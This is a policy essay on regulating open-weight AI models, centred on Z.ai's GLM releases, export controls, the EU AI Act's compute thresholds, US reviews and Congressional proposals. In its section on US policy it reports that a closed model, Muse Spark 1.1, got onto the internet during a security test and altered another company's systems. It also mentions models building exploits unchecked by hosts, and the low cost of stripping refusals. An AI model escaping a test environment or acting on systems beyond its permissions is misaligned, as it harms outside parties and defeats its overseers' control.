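A developer can also lose very little revenue by delaying the release of weights. If GLM-5.3 was on sale from launch day, as My Big Plunge reports, Z.ai could charge $18 to $168 a month for its coding plans while no other host had the weights. Publishing the results of the safety evaluation would have been better evidence of caution than the delay. The same question now arises with GLM-5.4, whose weights Z.ai has not yet published.

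## What can governments do about downloadable models?

Governments have the most control before a model's weights are public, when they can restrict access to chips, test the model or make its developer reduce the risks. Afterwards they can regulate hosting companies, decide what public agencies buy and prosecute misuse, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. They can also make society harder to attack, which helps whichever model an attacker uses.

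| When | What a government can do | What it can reach | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Restrict chips and access to data centres | Developers who need those chips for their next model | Finished models, and developers with other chips |
| At release | Require tests, documentation or a review | Developers on its territory or dependent on its market | Other developers, and anything already public |
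| At distribution | Regulate download sites and cloud companies | Casual users, and many who need to rent a server | Private copies and hosts abroad |
| In use | Set purchasing rules and prosecute misuse | Public agencies, contractors, and offenders it can identify and arrest | Most attackers abroad |
| In society | Speed up software fixes and screen orders for synthetic DNA | Attacks with any model, open or closed | Weaknesses that take years to repair |

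### Chips and data centres

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, three months after GLM-130B finished training on Nvidia's A100s. The restrictions did not cover published weights, and according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many Chinese developers built their first models on Meta's Llama. In January 2025 the US put Z.ai on the Entity List, so exporting American technology to it requires a licence. Z.ai released GLM-5 about a year later.

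Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, so a company can't avoid it by splitting one training run between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because of the risk that chips will be passed on.

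The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 40% of that capacity goes into the model's own arithmetic, 750 of them would need

6.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about nine months

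for a pre-training run the size of GLM-5's. A developer that stays within the limit could therefore still train such a model, but far too slowly to keep up with its rivals.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to say selling computing power was not an export, and that it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. Even if the rule survives, it can only slow the development of future models. It doesn't restrict GLM-5.3, which anyone outside China can run on chips they already have. It also gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei's chips.

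### Europe's exemption for open-source models

The European Union has the most detailed rules on release. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to do four things:

1. keep technical documentation for regulators
2. give companies that build on the model the information they need
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training data

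Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They don't have to publish the training data or code, so the Act is more lenient than the Open Source Initiative's definition. But the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that exclude commercial use or set extra terms for users above a certain size. GLM-5's MIT licence qualifies, but GLM-5.3's probably doesn't because it requires the largest hosting companies to undergo a security review.

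The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which under the Act means that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then meet all four duties and also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

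Pre-training GLM-5 took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 68% of the limit. But the Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. These would have to add more than 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, almost half the pre-training total, to put GLM-5 over the limit. That would be a lot for GLM-5. It is more plausible for GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and much more post-training, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit.

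The table compares GLM-5 with the two models from 2022, which came out before the Act applied. The Commission uses 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

| Model | Training compute | Where it would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | At most 7 × 10²² | Below the line for a general-purpose model |
| GLM-130B | 3.1 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| GLM-5, before post-training | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose, below the presumption of systemic risk |

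A limit on training compute is easy to write into law, but compute is a poor measure of danger. If GLM-5 had used all 744 billion parameters for every token, training it on the same text would have taken about 13 times the compute limit. Its mixture-of-experts design avoids most of that computation without necessarily making the model less capable of harm.

The Commission can therefore designate a model on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can consider the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, how autonomously the model works and how widely people use it. GLM-5.3's results on building software exploits would be a reasonable basis for designation. User numbers are a poor measure for open-weight models, because the Act presumes a large market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and people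 who run their own copies don't register with Z.ai.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That matters to Z.ai if it wants to sell subscriptions in Europe. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, withdrawal can stop official downloads and hosting, but copies that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

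People who modify a model mostly escape these duties. Under the guidelines, they become responsible for it as developers only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For GLM-5 that would be over 2 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than it takes to remove refusals. The EU's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor a model after its weights are public. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to companies that build on the model.

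### American policy since 2024

The United States has never required a developer to get permission before publishing weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It did not rule out restrictions, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

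In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded published weights. The exclusion is logical, since licensing each recipient is pointless when anyone can download the file, but it let developers avoid the controls by publishing their weights. The rule was never enforced, and the chip rule of November 2026 formally repealed it.

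The Trump administration went further in favour of openness. Under its AI Action Plan of July 2025, developers decide whether to release their models openly, and the government is to create a supportive environment for open models, for example by improving researchers' access to computing power. The administration values open models partly because they could become standards around the world.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 then created a voluntary review, in which developers can give the government access to a leading model for up to 30 days before other partners get it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the review also apparently leaves out open-weight models, and attributes this partly to lobbying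 by Nvidia and a group of smaller companies.

Leaving open-weight models out of pre-release reviews is hard to justify on safety grounds. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. A review before release is more valuable for that version because Meta won't be able to correct every copy afterwards.

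The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 doesn't fill the gap. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

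*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes commitments that apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", without distinguishing open models from closed ones. Read literally, they would cover a frontier model whose weights Meta or Nvidia publishes. But the companies also promise to monitor their models during deployment, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy. None of the Chinese companies that make the strongest open-weight models signed the accord.

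A bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, would make reviews compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. Reviewing models before release suits open weights, but Z.ai has little reason to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of access to the American market. That might persuade a company that sells there, but not one that gives its weights away.

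### China's support and its possible limits

China is best placed to control the release of open-weight models, since most of the leading ones come from its companies. So far it has encouraged those companies to publish. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and says that state investment funds and subsidized computing help developers bear heavy losses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how low prices can bring in users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users. By March 2026 people had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

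China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues find that the measures deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with tests for dangerous abilities. According to The Next Web, Graham Webster of Stanford told reporters that Chinese rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. The measures govern services offered to the public in China, so they have little effect on someone who runs GLM in another country.

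TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more specific advice. Tse and colleagues report that it recommends that developers and open-source communities work more closely to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and make clear who is responsible for security. The guidance doesn't set a capability level at which developers should keep the weights private. It also depends on users respecting the prohibitions, which the people most likely to cause harm won't do.

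*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. Such controls would let it block a Chinese company's release in advance, which neither the US nor the EU can do. China might adopt them to protect a commercial lead, but they would also reduce the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Download sites and cloud companies

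After Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration reportedly considered putting the company on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Sharma also doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

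The usual practical objection to a ban is that it would stop honest companies while criminals downloaded the weights from abroad. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that some people still obtain. Most users get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. The US can't easily enforce its laws against foreign hosts, so MacCarthy wants it to cooperate with China on a narrow list of shared dangers, as the two countries already do against online scam centres.

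His argument works better for GLM-5.3, which most people would have to run on rented servers, than for a small model that someone can copy from a friend and run on a laptop. For large models, control over hosts could therefore hinder misuse and make it easier to detect, though a well-funded group could buy its own hardware or rent it elsewhere.

Short of a ban, a government could require hosting companies to check customers who use powerful models for security work and to watch for obvious attacks. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, none of the hosting companies interrupted a model that was building attacks. These requirements would leave ordinary users alone and apply equally to American and Chinese models. Hosts would have to spend money, customers would lose some privacy, and defenders would need a quick way to prove who they are.

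Export controls can abruptly shut off a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Four days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that nobody could disable for all its users.

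### The House report on Chinese models

Congress has so far restricted models only through government purchasing. A December 2025 defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, and an order made public in October 2026 banned them from civilian federal systems, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed going much further. Their staff had spent seven months examining how three American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor software on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

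*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) shows convincingly that open-weight models are popular. In August, they received 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens, and most of them were Chinese. This isn't their share of the whole American market. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models, which probably raises the figure, but it doesn't count companies that run weights on their own machines. According to the report, American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token, but that is an extreme case, since GLM-5.2 cost about a quarter as much as Claude Opus for a typical task.

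The evidence of harm is weaker. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the investigation didn't establish that any of the three companies had suffered a cyberattack or leaked sensitive data because of a Chinese model. The report warns that ordinary tests might miss hidden faults. Uren finds this warning vague because it applies to any AI system, and points out that DoorDash already treats its models' inputs and outputs as untrusted.

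The chairmen also write that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their example is GLM-5.3, which matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months later. That lag is slightly shorter than six months, but it covers only one skill. Epoch AI's broader index still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The main ones fall into four groups:

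- Restrictions: bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.
- Tracing: set a standard for recording where a model comes from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
- Defence: share information about threats, coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents and set up a board to investigate serious ones.
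- An American alternative: give developers of open-weight models public computing power, shared testing, federal customers and lawful access to leading American models for training.

None of this is law yet. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

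Tracing models looks like the most useful restrictive measure, because a company can rename and adapt a model so that its customers no longer know which one they are using. A federal ban would be hard to enforce without tracing. Purchasing rules can also influence companies that want government business. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

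But purchasing rules don't stop criminals from using these models. The chairmen cite attacks on several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Hacking a bank is already a crime, whatever the software, so governments hardly need a new offence for AI. They need to identify the attacker and get cooperation from the country where that person lives.

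### Faster fixes and biosecurity

Governments can also reduce what an attacker can achieve with any model. Many companies take far longer to install a security fix than an attacker with GLM-5.3 needs to build an exploit. A government could set deadlines for power grid operators and hospitals to install fixes, require makers of routers and phones to supply updates for longer, and pay for help where operators lack the money. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the American agency that helps defend such systems. Faster fixes would be useful even without AI, and they don't require anyone to decide which models are too dangerous.

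In biology, the equivalent is to control access to the materials someone would need to use the information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check customers' identities and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. The AI Action Plan proposed that federally funded institutions buy only from suppliers that do this. Screening works even if the customer used an altered model on a private computer, but it fails if a supplier elsewhere doesn't screen or if someone can make the material without ordering it. Disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment help in those cases too, but they take years to build.

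### The case for restricting release

The best argument for restriction is that developers gain customers and publicity from a release while others bear the risk. A hospital has no say in the release of a model that a criminal later uses to shut down its systems. Because nobody can undo a release, it seems reasonable to require strong evidence of safety beforehand and to let someone other than the developer judge that evidence.

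Such a rule could cover only the few open-weight models that come close to the frontier each year. It could be worthwhile without stopping every criminal, because even a delay of several months helps defenders.

One country can't restrict open-weight models effectively on its own. An essay in Just Security argues that holding back American models would hardly slow China and would leave governments and universities around the world to build on Chinese ones. Another Just Security essay argues that export controls would end open access, because developers would have to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse in the US. Restriction therefore makes most sense for specific dangerous models and with China's agreement.

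### The case for supporting open weights

Supporters of open models worry more about concentration of power. If only closed models are any good, a few companies and the governments that can put pressure on them decide who may use advanced AI and for what. The order to Anthropic in June shows that this concern is realistic, since a single letter from one government cut off customers all over the world, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models make such interference with access to information harder.

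Open weights spread only part of this power. A university can keep GLM-5.3 and study it, but lacks the computing power to train its successor. Supporters of openness therefore have good reason to want public computing power as well as freedom to publish.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in better models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that his argument rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. It recommends a mix of open and closed models. Closed developers have kept investing heavily while strong free alternatives were available, which is some evidence against Ball's claim.

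### Dependence on foreign models

Both sides of the debate appeal to national independence. The House chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, which American phone companies bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace Chinese equipment in those companies' networks. But downloadable weights can look safer to countries without leading developers of their own, since no foreign supplier can switch them off.

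In the most persuasive account, Sharma argues that the comparison with Huawei doesn't apply to the weights, which a country can copy and keep forever, but does apply to the hardware and services around them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI service that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Chinese companies also offer cloud services and train engineers abroad. If a country's software and skilled staff all depend on one family of models, switching to another becomes expensive.

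Dependence on American or Chinese technology is shallow so far. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on models from both countries. A government that wants to stay independent can do the same, and can require its agencies to test a replacement before they commit to a model.

Sharma thinks the US should compete by offering good open models along with affordable computing power and finance. The House chairmen's proposal for a national open-weight initiative is similar, though it is aimed first at American companies. If Beijing restricted exports of its best weights, countries that rely on Chinese models would keep the ones they have but gradually fall behind because they couldn't download the newer versions.
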